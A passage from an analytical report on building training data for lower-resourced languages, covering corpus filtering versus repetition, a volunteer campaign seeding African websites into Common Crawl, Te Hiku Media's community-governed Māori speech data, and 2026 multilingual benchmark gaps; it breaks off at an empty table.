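The filtered corpus is better for short training, but the original overtakes it after about five and a half passes. The 90% figure is invented, so the exact crossing point means little, but any steady decline in the value of repeats eventually favours the corpus with more good text. If bad text does harm, the filtered corpus stays ahead for longer.

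Experiments on real text suggest that the first few repeats help a lot. *Repetition over Diversity* (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, 2026) summarises earlier work in which returns began to diminish after four passes. *Recycling the Web* (2025) limits repeats to four in its main experiments for this reason. *Repetition over Diversity* also cites a study which found that up to ten passes over strictly filtered text could beat one pass over a collection ten times as large.

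Aynetdinov and colleagues tested the trade-off on the German part of FineWeb2. They selected 28 billion tokens of coherent, informative and educational text and trained a model on it for 3.6 passes. It averaged 39.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 34.4% for a model that read 100 billion randomly sampled tokens once. It still led after 7.2 passes, when the other model had read 200 billion different tokens. Another team's filtered German corpus, repeated 4.8 times, gave only 33.1%, so repetition helps only if the text is well chosen. Like the quality classifiers, the successful filter favoured educational pages, which may explain part of its advantage because the benchmarks included school science questions.

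German has so much web text that the model trained on random pages never had to repeat any. Even the selected 28 billion tokens are more than the Pretoria group's whole collection. In a lower-resourced language, a developer would soon have to repeat the unfiltered text too, as in the lower rows of the table.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied that situation with a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, similar in size to the Basque corpora. They trained models on the full sample and on five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of the tokens, until the models stopped improving or the computing budget ran out. They then measured how well each model predicted English text from other collections. With 15 million parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text never caught up with most of the others. With 330 million or more,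 it eventually beat all five, although an English filter had rejected 72% of the sample. Even adding pages of shuffled words eventually improved the larger models, except at the largest amount tested, where the model was still improving when training ended.

The German and English results are compatible because the German team fixed the amount of training, while Mohri and colleagues kept training until the extra text helped. Mohri's team still expects filtering to help when computing power is limited, as it usually is for teams working on smaller languages.

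### When the smaller corpus can still be better

A developer with a small model or a short training run therefore has good reason to filter strictly. The same may be true for a model already trained on other languages, as the Acehnese Wikipedia experiment suggested.

The kind of bad text matters too. Mohri and colleagues argue that large models can ignore text that looks different from good text, but will learn a false statement if it appears often enough in their training data. They found few pages that contradicted the answers to a set of English test questions, but their sample dated from before 2023, when the web had less AI-generated text. Bad text could do more harm in a small language with many unintelligible translations, because the nonsense uses real words from the language and the model may have too little good text to tell the two apart. No experiment here tests this, but it is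 a reason to remove such pages even if some good ones are lost too.

The Lingala and Oromo filters in the 2021 audit lost half the correct sentences, but a filter doesn't have to lose that much. In *Language Representation Models for Low- and Medium-Resource Languages*, Daðason (2025) tested an Icelandic filter that groups pages by simple features, such as the share of common words, without labelled examples. Its F1 score was 98.3%, compared with 99.0% for a classifier trained on labelled pages. The test included only clearly good and clearly bad documents, so losses on ordinary web text are probably higher.

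Repeated passes can teach a model more about the words and sentence patterns in the remaining text, but they cannot restore what the filter removed. If the filter discarded every page in an eastern dialect, the model will not learn that dialect from a hundred passes over the western pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) recommends filtering mainly to remove bad text at scale, because small high-quality sets are too uniform to train on.

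One compromise is to train on everything first and finish with the filtered text, so that the model sees the rarer words at least once. In German, a model trained this way averaged 37.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 34.4% for random text and 39.2% for the filtered text alone. The benchmarks did not test dialects or local vocabulary, where the discarded pages would be most likely to help.

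## Volunteers who added African websites to Common Crawl

Filters can only select from pages that a crawler has already stored. A group of volunteers tried to increase the number of stored pages in African languages. Data Science for Social Impact, a laboratory in Pretoria, describes their campaign in the October 2026 report on its AfirkaLLM project. Eighty-five contributors in 19 countries listed 700 web addresses in 34 languages as starting points for Common Crawl's crawler. The late-2025 crawl then held 343,000 more pages in African languages than the previous one. Pages in Setswana, spoken mainly in Botswana and South Africa, increased by 279%. Pages in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, increased by 259%, and pages in Luganda, a language of Uganda, by 160%.

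The laboratory also reports 28.75 million pages from 15,561 domains, which it calls a 38-fold expansion in African domains. It does not define the starting figure, but a 38-fold increase implies about 410 domains. That is implausibly few for all of Africa in an earlier crawl, but a likely number for the sites on a list of 700 addresses. The 38-fold figure therefore probably compares the domains crawled with those on the volunteers' list, not with the African domains already in the archive.

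Most of the 28.75 million pages cannot have been labelled as African-language. Purdue RCAC (2026), a university computing centre that keeps a copy of the archive, reports that the January 2026 crawl contained 2.30 billion pages. The African-language share of 0.057% comes to about 1.3 million pages, less than 5% of 28.75 million. The rest of the 28.75 million were presumably in English, French, Arabic or Portuguese, or in African languages that Common Crawl's detector does not cover.

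### How a crawler reaches a site

A crawler begins with a list of known addresses, called seeds. It fetches each page, adds any new links to a queue and repeats the process. Because it cannot follow every link, its operators limit how far it goes. In one of its older crawls, Common Crawl went at most six links away from the homepages of the top 60 million hosts and domains. It also started from random samples of other pages, including 2 million in 130 less-represented languages.

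Suppose a radio station in Bangui publishes its news in Sango, and the only links to its site are on a social network that blocks crawlers. The crawler can't reach the site by following links, but a listener who knows the address can add it to the list. The crawler can then reach the station's archive and the sites the station links to, such as those of a parish or a school that no large site mentions.

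Common Crawl also maps the links between domains. Its map for the crawls from November 2025 to January 2026 has 122.3 million domains, and 62.6% have no recorded links to any other. The largest group in which every domain can be reached from every other contains 26.5% of the domains. These figures show that a crawl's starting points affect which domains it can reach, but they don't measure how much of the web is out of reach, because a crawler can still enter many domains outside this group through one-way links.

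Crawling every address with an African country ending would find only some of the African sites. Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) describes a list of Arabic sites in which only about 15% of domains had a country ending, and some of those endings were misleading. For instance, sites about the Middle East often use ".me", which belongs to Montenegro.

Since late 2024, Common Crawl has asked speakers to help it collect addresses of websites in languages other than English through its Web Languages Project. In announcing the project, Common Crawl (2024) explained that its small team speaks "but a handful of languages". By September 2025, 67 people had supplied more than 4,700 addresses, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025). The African campaign required little work from each person, since its 700 addresses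 come to about eight per contributor.

Seeds can also help with sites the crawler has visited before. Researchers in Qatar extracted the 30,000 Arabic domains from 80 old Common Crawl archives, and ten native speakers spent about four months judging 20 articles from each domain. Common Crawl removed the poor and unreachable sites, which left 19,001, and found only 46% of these in its three latest crawls. It no longer detected any Arabic on 801 of the domains it found, so a seed list also needs upkeep.

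### How much of the growth came from the campaign

The laboratory credits the campaign with the 343,000 additional pages. The timing fits, and adding websites is a sound way to increase the number of pages crawled, but the figure is the difference between two consecutive crawls, and other things changed between them. Common Crawl notes that the number of pages it releases varies with the available seeds, the schedule for revisiting old pages and problems in running the crawler.

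The number of new addresses in a crawl varies from month to month by far more than the African gain. Common Crawl's *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) counts 626 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, while its *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) counts 479 million. The difference of 147 million is more than 400 times the African gain. An unrelated change in which sites the crawler visited could have added or removed many thousands of African pages. If the earlier crawl happened to capture unusually few pages in African languages, part of the rise was a return to the usual level.

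Growth rates for single languages are even harder to interpret, because the laboratory selected the largest ones and gives no page counts for them. If Sango had 1,000 pages before, growth of 259% would mean 2,590 new ones, which a single news archive could supply. That would be a real gain for Sango, quite possibly from one volunteer's work, but it would not mean that the crawler covers the Sango web well.

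Language labels can make the reported gain too low or too high. Common Crawl counts each page under the first language that its detector, CLD2, returns. CLD2 recognises only 28 African languages, so if all 34 languages on the volunteers' list are African, at least six of them could not show any growth. Common Crawl has collected web addresses for Chokwe, spoken in Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but lists the language as unrecognised. CLD2 may also mislabel new English pages as African-language pages. If it gave an African label to one in a thousand of the 28.75 million pages, that alone would account for 28,750 pages, or 8% of the reported gain.

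Common Crawl's public index lists every stored address with its language labels, so researchers could test the claim. They could count how many of the added pages came from the seeded sites, or from sites the crawler reached through them, and check whether those pages still appeared several crawls later. They could also compare the languages on the volunteers' list with African languages nobody seeded. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to believe the campaign caused some of the growth, perhaps most of it, but 343,000 is the change between two crawls, not a measurement of the campaign's effect.

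### Two language identifiers that have to agree

The laboratory's own pipeline, AfriCC, shortlisted 892,000 pages from the enlarged crawl and kept 109,062, or 12%. Two language identifiers, AfroLID and GlotLID, gave matching language labels for each page that AfriCC kept.

The gain in precision depends on whether the two tools make the same mistakes. Take a million pages, 1,000 of them in Luganda, and two identifiers that each have 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Assume that each finds or misses Luganda pages independently of the other:

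| Rule | Luganda pages kept | Other pages kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One identifier | 900 | 999 | 47% | 90% |
| Both agree, unrelated errors | 810 | 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
| Both agree, half of the errors shared | 810 | 500 | 62% | 81% |

The laboratory calls its two detectors, AfroLID and GlotLID, independent, but they were trained on some of the same kinds of text. *AfroLID* (2022) lists religious texts, news, government and health documents and selected web pages as training data. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* reports that GlotLID was trained on Wikipedia, religious texts and news sites. Both may therefore recognise the language of scripture more easily than that of a forum post.

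The tools differ usefully on one common error, though. AfroLID's labels are all African languages, so it will give an English article from a Kampala newspaper an African label unless a confidence cut-off rejects the label. GlotLID can label the article as English, and the article is then removed because the tools disagree. This matters a great deal because most pages the crawl collected from the African sites were not in African languages.

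Requiring both tools to agree lowers recall. If one tool finds a share *r*₁ of the pages in a language and the other finds *r*₂, the share found by both is at most the smaller of the two and at least *r*₁ + *r*₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. With 50% and 80%, for example, it lies between 30% and 50%. The maximum may be low here because AfroLID looks weak on web text. Its F1 score was 95.9% on its developers' test data but 43.5% on the CommonLID lines in languages it covers. Many of the 783,000 rejected pages were surely English or junk, but some were probably good. When Fedorova and colleagues required two identifiers to agree, they lost all the text from a set of Twitter accounts.

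The two tools cannot agree on a language that only one of them covers, so recall for that language is zero. *AfroScope* (2026), a study of language identification for Africa, counts 523 African languages in GlotLID's training text and 513 in AfroLID's. Even if GlotLID covered every language in AfroLID's list, the rule could confirm pages in at most 513 of the continent's more than 2,000 languages. *AfroScope* combines both sets of training text and adds text derived from speech in 103 languages. A tool trained on the combination can cover a language found in either set, but no second tool checks its labels.

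Pages in a language that both tools recognize can still be rejected if the tools use different codes for it. Kiswahili appears in the laboratory's pool under two codes, "swh" and "swa". If one identifier returned "swh" and the other "swa", a program that simply compared the labels would reject every Kiswahili page. The laboratory knows about the two codes but does not describe how AfriCC matches labels.

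The volunteers' list could make some of this strictness unnecessary. A single identifier did badly in the example above because only one page in a thousand was in Luganda. On a site where half the pages are in Luganda, the same identifier would have a precision of 99.9%, and adding a second would mainly discard good pages. A developer could accept one tool's label on sites that a speaker has vouched for and require two tools to agree elsewhere. This would also admit languages that only one tool covers.

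### What the new pages add to training

The 109,062 pages make up about 1% of a collection of 10.2 million documents. The laboratory's wider pool of 16.5 million documents comes mostly from existing corpora such as FineWeb2 and HPLT. Documents in that pool average about 1,100 tokens, so at the same length the new pages would add roughly 120 million tokens to its 18.6 billion. FineWeb2's latest crawl dates from 2024, so that corpus will benefit from the volunteers' web addresses only if its developers release a new version.

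The pool has under ten thousand tokens in each of 86 languages, which is less than nine documents of average length. One small website could multiply the amount of text in such a language several times over. The laboratory gives only the total number of new pages, so it is unclear how many are in these languages.

The project focuses on 40 languages and plans to reduce the imbalance between them with a "temper lever", its term for a setting that controls how heavily the smaller ones are sampled. Kiswahili has about 3.5 billion tokens in the pool. With square-root sampling, each page in a language with one million tokens would appear in training about 59 times as often as each Kiswahili page. Another million tokens in that language would lower the figure to 42, so new pages reduce repetition as well as adding words and subjects.

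The laboratory's October account covers only the data. It leaves the training results, computing costs and remaining gaps to three later instalments, so it contains no evidence that the campaign improved a model. In a separate project, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026, *AfriqueLLM*) continued training existing open models on text in 20 African languages. They note that this kind of training often brings only limited improvement in demanding skills such as mathematical reasoning, and they attribute this partly to corpora that cover subjects unevenly and lack the knowledge a task needs. If the new pages are mostly news and scripture, a model will probably learn more vocabulary from them than mathematics. Volunteers could therefore look for school materials and science sites, where these exist.

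### Speakers who also set the filters

BigScience, an earlier international collaboration of volunteer researchers, gave speakers a larger part in the work. It compiled the ROOTS corpus in 2022 to train its language model BLOOM. ROOTS held 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. About 62% came from sources that participants had chosen and documented, and the rest from the web corpus OSCAR.

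When participants had named a website, BigScience took the site's pages from existing Common Crawl archives. Selecting by address could find mislabeled pages that selecting by language label would miss, but not pages the crawler had never stored. The African campaign added pages to the crawl itself, so anyone who uses Common Crawl can benefit from them.

For the OSCAR part, people fluent in each language set its filter thresholds using a tool that showed which documents each setting would remove. They could notice when a rule discarded ordinary prose, whereas the speakers in the later audits read only the text that the filters had kept. This method takes hours of a fluent reader's time per language, which is hard to find for a thousand languages, and FineWeb2 used formulas instead. AfriCC falls between the two, with people choosing the starting addresses and programs selecting which pages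 to keep.

ROOTS remained unbalanced despite careful selection. Its 22 Niger-Congo languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Setswana, together made up well under 0.1% of the corpus.

### Languages that are hardly written online

The volunteers' 34 languages are fewer than 2% of those spoken in Africa. More volunteers could extend the list, but only to languages that have websites. AfroLID's developers searched for newspapers in all 54 African countries, and for blogs, forums, religious texts and earlier datasets. They found text in 528 languages, about a quarter of the total, and 11 of these had fewer than 2,000 sentences. The search surely missed some sites, particularly ones that only local readers know, but it is unlikely that all of the other 1,500 or so languages have websites.

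Crawlers do not collect some digital writing, such as messages in private chat groups or articles on sites whose owners refuse crawlers. Other text may be in the archive but missing from the language statistics, because Common Crawl runs its language detector only on ordinary web pages. A Luganda schoolbook stored as a PDF, for example, does not count towards Luganda's share.

Recorded speech is the main source left for a language that people speak every day but seldom write, and its speakers may want a say in who uses the recordings.

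## The Māori speech archive and other datasets governed by speakers

Te Hiku Media, a radio station in Kaitaia in the far north of New Zealand, has built software that transcribes spoken Māori, using decades of recordings and ten days of intense volunteer work. The station belongs to five local Māori tribes and refuses to release its data openly. Māori has about 71,000 highly proficient speakers, and about 120,000 more people can hold a conversation in it.

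### Speech as a source of text

*Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues at Te Hiku (2024), describes a test set of about 10.5 hours of speech containing 89,277 words, or roughly 8,500 an hour. At that rate, one or two hours of transcribed conversation could double the text available in many of the smallest languages in the Pretoria group's African pool.

Recordings also preserve ways of speaking that people rarely write down. Duncan and colleagues wanted examples of speakers switching between Māori and English mid-conversation, and found them only in speech, mostly from community meetings. They also point out that many Indigenous languages had no writing system before colonisation, and that non-native speakers wrote most of the early texts.

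Speech data is also needed for tools that people can use without reading or typing. CLEAR Global, a non-profit that helps aid organisations communicate in local languages, estimates in its guide *Collecting voice data for low-resource languages* that around four billion people have no access to voice technology in their language.

### Three hundred hours in ten days

Te Hiku's own history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), explains how the project began. The station had long broadcast interviews with native-speaking elders, partly to pass on the Māori spoken in the region. After digitising thousands of hours of audio in 2017, its staff began transcribing interviews by hand and found the work very slow. In 2018 they won funding to automate the transcription.

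A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with their transcripts, which Te Hiku mostly lacked. Its staff therefore asked people to read prepared phrases aloud, so that each recording already had a transcript. They contacted every Māori community group they could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that submitted the most recordings, according to *Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022). One teacher recorded 4,000 phrases.

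NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases in ten days. They produced more than 300 hours of speech, or about seven minutes for each person who signed up. The prize was one reason people took part. Te Hiku had also promised contributors that they would still own their audio, and it had been broadcasting in Māori for almost thirty years.

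Collection continued after the campaign. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) reports that by 2022 Te Hiku had 505 hours of contributed phrases and had reviewed 148 of them. Reviewers rated 17% as poor, for reasons such as mispronunciation. The station also held 3,500 hours of audio with notes on the speakers and topics.

Te Hiku trained its first recogniser on nearly 400 hours of the contributed speech. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that the training data later grew to about 5,000 hours and the word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. The word error rate compares a program's output with a correct transcript:

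word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / (words in the correct transcript)

At a 10% word error rate, a 200-word news item would contain about 20 errors. NVIDIA reports 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. Accuracy improved because Te Hiku used more data and adopted a newer type of model.

### A better score and a worse transcript

One of Te Hiku's models dropped text when a second person began to speak. The engineers trained a new version that handled this better and had a lower word error rate. But the station's language specialists, who read the transcripts as well as the scores, found that the new version had introduced a different problem.

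In the far north, native speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h". They say "hakarongo" for "whakarongo" (to listen) but spell it with "wh". Earlier models had spelled such words correctly, but the new model sometimes spelled them as they were pronounced, turning "whakamua" (forward) into "haka mua", which makes no sense. Te Hiku decided not to use the model until this was fixed.

An average score can hide such a fault. Suppose 2% of all words have this pronunciation and the model splits half of them in two. Each split counts as up to two errors, one wrong word and one added word, so the error rate rises by at most 2 percentage points. If the model improves by 3 points on other speech, its overall score still gets better.

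The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had strengthened the link between the sound and the letter "h". They added about 90 hours of volunteers' recordings with many regional accents, along with more than 500 hours of artificially combined Māori and English speech. This solved the problem and lowered the error rate further. The team did not test the two additions separately, so it is unclear how much the volunteers' recordings contributed.

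### Guardianship instead of open release

Te Hiku describes itself as the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of the recordings, not their owner. Its Kaitiakitanga licence requires users to respect the people the data came from and to pass any benefit back to them. Anyone who wants to use the station's speech tools through its programming interface must first sign a binding agreement. The agreement forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text or speech (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*). People who submit their own recordings to the tools remain the guardians of those recordings.

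The main argument against open release is that speakers may be less able than large companies to use open data. According to Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, most Māori and other Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from publicly available tools and data. A large company could turn the recordings into a product and sell it back to the speakers before they had built their own. Te Hiku's history connects this risk with colonisation, during which New Zealand suppressed the language and outsiders used Indigenous knowledge without permission or payment.

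OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on 680,000 hours of web audio, including 1,381 hours of Māori, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023). The Māori portion is more than three times as much as Te Hiku used for its first model, although it isn't clear how much of the audio was correctly labelled. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2023) quotes, Te Hiku's developers ask who gave OpenAI this data and the right to build on it.

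Consent is also more complicated for older recordings. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that Te Hiku uses only material contributed with full consent. But someone who gave a radio interview in the 1990s is unlikely to have considered speech recognition, and many of the elders have since died. Their families or tribes have to decide for them, which is a practical reason to give control to a group.

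A voice can also identify its speaker in a way that most text cannot. The Waikato Herald reports that researchers at the University of Waikato built a synthetic Māori voice so realistic that people close to the original speaker struggled to tell the two apart. The university has not released it publicly. Keegan, a researcher on the project, is discussing guardianship with the speaker's three tribes, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026).

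The legal protection is limited. The licence binds those who sign the agreement, but probably does little to stop someone from copying a public broadcast. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy rights.

### Who chooses, who checks and who may use the data

Volunteers in the African crawl campaign chose websites, and those in FineWeb-C rated pages, but neither group controlled who could use the resulting data. Other projects vary in how much control they give speakers.

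Masakhane is a largely volunteer network of researchers working on African languages. Its members choose which problems to work on, often in their own languages, and the speakers who label text commonly become co-authors of the resulting papers. Co-authorship is valuable to researchers but worth little to speakers in other occupations, such as farming. Masakhane generally publishes its results openly.

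Volunteers for Mozilla's Common Voice project submit sentences, read them aloud and check one another's recordings. These checks catch misread sentences but may let through sentences that no fluent speaker would say. Common Voice releases its recordings into the public domain, so a company can use them in a product without asking or paying anyone.

The Mozilla Data Collective, a newer data-sharing platform, lets communities set their own terms for the datasets they upload. The platform suits groups that want to share some data without giving up all control, but they still have to collect the data and decide on the terms.

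CLEAR Global owns TWB Voice, a platform where people sign up to record speech for particular projects. It works with partner organisations, so a collection can start from a specific need, such as a chatbot for health advice. Its guide recommends noting details such as each speaker's age and gender, so that developers can see who is missing from a dataset.

Legal researchers wrote the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence with African language data in mind. Broadly, it lets people in developing countries use the data freely if they credit its source, but requires those in richer countries to also share benefits with the communities that supplied it. This addresses Te Hiku's worry about unequal resources while keeping the data open to local developers. The terms are hard to enforce because someone has to notice when a foreign company uses the data and then agree with the company on what it owes.

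### The Gates coalition

On 21 September 2026, the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 partners, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Masakhane and the Mozilla Data Collective. Within five years, the partners want an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are underrepresented in AI to be able to use it in their own language and voice. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists four areas of work: openly licensed data, tests of progress, working tools, and safe use that protects privacy and consent.

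The partners gave themselves a year to work out the coalition's structure and governance. Pollard (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* that a secretariat will track what each partner has promised. The commitment, published in the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, names no languages and sets no minimum accuracy, so it is not yet clear what would count as success.

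A goal measured in people also favours large languages. The 190,000 people who can hold a conversation in Māori are less than 0.01% of 3.4 billion. The coalition could reach its target without improving AI in most of the languages that have almost no text.

The partners also have to reconcile two aims of their commitment, supporting data sovereignty and making "non-proprietary data open to every builder". A community that wants Te Hiku's kind of control could keep its data out of the open collection, but might then receive less help from the coalition. Te Hiku has not signed the commitment.

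The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI, 2026) joined the commitment but warned that its scale would matter only if the partners followed through. CODI asked technology developers to test their systems on lower-resourced languages. In October, Togo started its own effort and asked citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations for AI models (Barker, 2026, *Africa's AI challenge*).

### How much data is enough, and what it costs

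In July 2026, CODI published a framework for determining a language's "minimum viable dataset", meaning what the language needs in order to be useful in AI. *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* (2026) describes a process in which communities assess how well AI represents their language and choose a goal, such as making the language searchable online or building a translation tool, then identify the data it requires. The framework also covers cultural accuracy and community control, so a large dataset taken without consent would fall short.

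Community datasets are tiny compared with the web, but they can be large enough for a specific goal. Nearly 400 hours of speech were enough for Te Hiku's first speech recogniser. At 8,500 words an hour, those recordings would contain about 3.4 million words, far too few to train a general chatbot from scratch. The 5,000 hours in the later dataset would contain about 43 million, still less than a tenth of the Swahili words in FineWeb2.

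The cost depends mostly on how much work goes into each hour. The $5,000 prize comes to about $16 for each of the first 310 hours, but this leaves out staff, software and checking. For conversations, Te Hiku has one person transcribe the audio and a senior language expert review it. Suppose the two need eight hours of paid work per recorded hour, at $20 an hour. The cost is then $160 per recorded hour, or about two cents a word:

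| Amount of speech | Words | Cost of transcription |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8,500 | $160 |
| 400 hours | 3.4 million | $64,000 |
| 5,000 hours | 43 million | $800,000 |
| 67,000 hours, to match FineWeb2's Swahili | 570 million | $10.7 million |

The pay and working time in the table are invented, but it shows why a community might be able to afford a speech recogniser but not a web-sized corpus. Large funders can pay for much more. Google is funding Project Vaani, which aims to collect more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India. Transcribing all of it would produce about 1.3 billion words at the same number of words per hour, spread over many languages and dialects.

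The first recordings can also make later ones quicker to transcribe. Te Hiku uses its recogniser to transcribe its archive faster, according to *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020). People still need to correct the draft transcripts, or the recogniser's mistakes could end up in the next training set.

Tools cost money to run and improve even after a community has collected the data. New Zealand's government awarded Te Hiku NZ$13 million for its wider language platform, as Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform* reports. The synthetic voice from Waikato relies on hosting and computing that a company donated for one year. Communities without this kind of support may be able to collect a dataset but not keep a tool running.

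### Whose speech, and what kind

Volunteers rarely represent the full range of a language's speakers. Te Hiku recruited through community groups, so it probably missed people who belonged to none. Its test set over-represents the dialect of the far north, and 23 of its 37 speakers are men, partly because men do most of the speaking at the community gatherings that supplied the mixed Māori and English speech.

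The web is not representative either, and a project that records who is speaking can at least look for gaps. Te Hiku reports separate scores for different kinds of speech, including that of four native speakers born before 1930. Those elders grew up with little English at home, and restoring their way of speaking is the project's main aim. One version of the recogniser improved on their speech but got slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on mixed speech. Te Hiku accepted this, although younger people and learners are the most likely to use the tool. A community can reasonably make that choice, but it disadvantages some of its members.

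Recordings of people reading sentences aloud are easy to collect because the transcripts already exist, but the sentences can sound unnatural, especially when translated from English. Duncan and colleagues examined the Māori part of FLEURS, a widely used speech test whose sentences were translated from Wikipedia by professionals. Language specialists found grammatical errors that learners typically make, and a translator had described heavy traffic with a word for physical or emotional weight. The specialists judged the pronunciation of two of the four speakers to be poor.

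| | FLEURS, Māori | Te Hiku's test set |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 4 | 37 |
| Sentences | 1,211 | 4,835 |
| Different sentences | 421 | 4,588 |
| Words | 30,794 | 89,277 |
| Different words | 2,033 | 6,402 |

Some of the difference in vocabulary arises because Te Hiku's set is larger and also includes English. But the test a developer chooses can change which model looks better. Te Hiku's recogniser got worse on FLEURS as it improved on the elders' speech, so a developer who tested only on FLEURS would have rejected those improvements.

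Te Hiku's volunteers also read phrases aloud, which produced enough paired speech and text to build a first recogniser. The station could then add natural conversation from its archive. Communities without an archive would have to record conversations and pay people to transcribe them.

### Unpaid work and closed data

Relying on volunteers can mean that people with little money work for free so that others can profit. Reading for seven minutes is a small favour, but reading 4,000 phrases aloud takes about six hours. Te Hiku replies that the contributors keep their rights and that any benefits return to Māori communities. This is a better arrangement than giving recordings to a company for nothing, though it depends on the station keeping its promise. Common Voice cannot promise the same, because anyone may use its data.

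Paying contributors is fairer where people need the income, but it raises costs and can reward quantity over quality, as can a prize for the most recordings. Paying only for recordings that pass a speaker's review would help, as long as contributors know the standard in advance and can challenge a rejection.

Restrictive licences can also keep a language out of open models. A Māori student who wants to build a new recogniser cannot simply download Te Hiku's data, and the licence forbids using the station's tools to build a rival dataset. Outsiders also cannot check the 10% error rate, because the station keeps its test set private. Duncan and colleagues say they share data and tools with people working on Māori speech recognition who contact them, but the station decides who gets access.

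Te Hiku is better placed than most communities to restrict access to its data because it has an archive, government funding and staff who build the tools themselves. If a smaller language has no such organisation, a closed dataset may go unused, and speakers could gain more by sharing it on conditions. Releasing a dataset is hard to reverse, though, because the community cannot recall the copies, whereas it can open a restricted dataset later.

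## What unequal data does to models across languages

In most lower-resourced languages, the leading models still answer less accurately than in English and cost more to use, sometimes several times as much. The accuracy gap has narrowed quickly since 2024, at least in the few dozen languages that developers test.

### Measuring fairness

Fairness across languages can mean that a model scores the same on the same questions in every language. The usual measure is the gap between its score in English and its score in another language. A stricter measure is its lowest score in any language. Fairness can also mean that the same content costs the same to process in every language.

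Developers often publish an average score instead, and the result depends on how much each language counts. Suppose two models take the same test in four languages (all figures invented):

| | Speakers (millions) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest language | 900 | 95% | 92% |
| Second largest | 90 | 85% | 88% |
| Third largest | 9 | 60% | 78% |
| Smallest | 1 | 40% | 70% |
| Average weighted by speakers | | 93.7% | 91.5% |
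| Average weighted by language | | 70.0% | 82.0% |

Model A is better if every speaker counts equally, but Model B is much better if every language counts equally. The smallest language barely affects the average weighted by speakers, just as the small corpora barely affected the averages over sentences in the 2021 audit. The average weighted by language has the opposite weakness, because a developer could raise it a lot by improving performance in a language that few people speak.

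The other measures can mislead too. A developer can raise the lowest score by leaving the worst-served language out of the test, and the gap to English narrows if the English score falls. Anthropic reported an average gap to English of 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.8, down from 3.6 for Opus 4.7, in the system card it published with the model in May 2026. Half of that narrowing came from a drop in the English score, from 93.4% to 92.9%.

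### The gap in 2026

These scores come from Global MMLU, a version of the MMLU general knowledge test in 42 languages. Anthropic ran it on its own models and on two competitors:

| Language | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9% | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| 15 high-resource languages, average | 91.6% | 93.1% | 91.5% |
| 14 mid-resource languages, average | 91.4% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
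| 12 low-resource languages, average | 87.4% | 90.3% | 88.3% |
| Nepali | 90.9% | 92.6% | 90.9% |
| Amharic | 89.3% | 91.0% | 89.1% |
| Swahili | 89.2% | 91.3% | 89.2% |
| Kyrgyz | 88.9% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
| Chichewa | 85.6% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Yoruba | 84.4% | 88.4% | 83.8% |
| Igbo | 82.9% | 89.3% | 86.4% |

The middle group, which includes Hindi, Telugu and Filipino, scores almost as high as the group with French and Chinese. The remaining gap is mostly in African languages. Opus 4.8 gets 17.1% of the questions wrong in Igbo, 2.4 times its error rate of 7.1% in English.

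All twelve low-resource languages in the test have millions of speakers. The test does not include Dagbani, Sango or Fijian, so the worst score across all languages is probably much lower than any in the table.

For its later models, Anthropic has published averages without a score for each language. It reports 93.2% for Claude Mythos 5 and 94.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's average over 42 languages is higher than Opus 4.8's score in English alone, which suggests progress outside English. But a model could score 74% in one language and 94.5% in the other 41 and still average 94.0%.

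The gaps are smaller in the major languages of India. MILU tests culturally specific knowledge in English and ten of these languages. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.7% in English, 92.8% in Hindi and 87.0% in Malayalam, its lowest score on the test.

The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found less favourable results on a broader test of African languages, though for older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. It used AfroBench-Lite, which covers seven tasks in 14 languages. Every model did better in English than in the African languages on average. Translation was notably harder than the other six tasks, especially from English or French into an African language.

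### Progress since 2024

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) shows how wide the gap was two years earlier. OpenAI worked with outside researchers to translate ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, into five African languages:

| Model | English | Swahili | Hausa | Amharic | Northern Sotho | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
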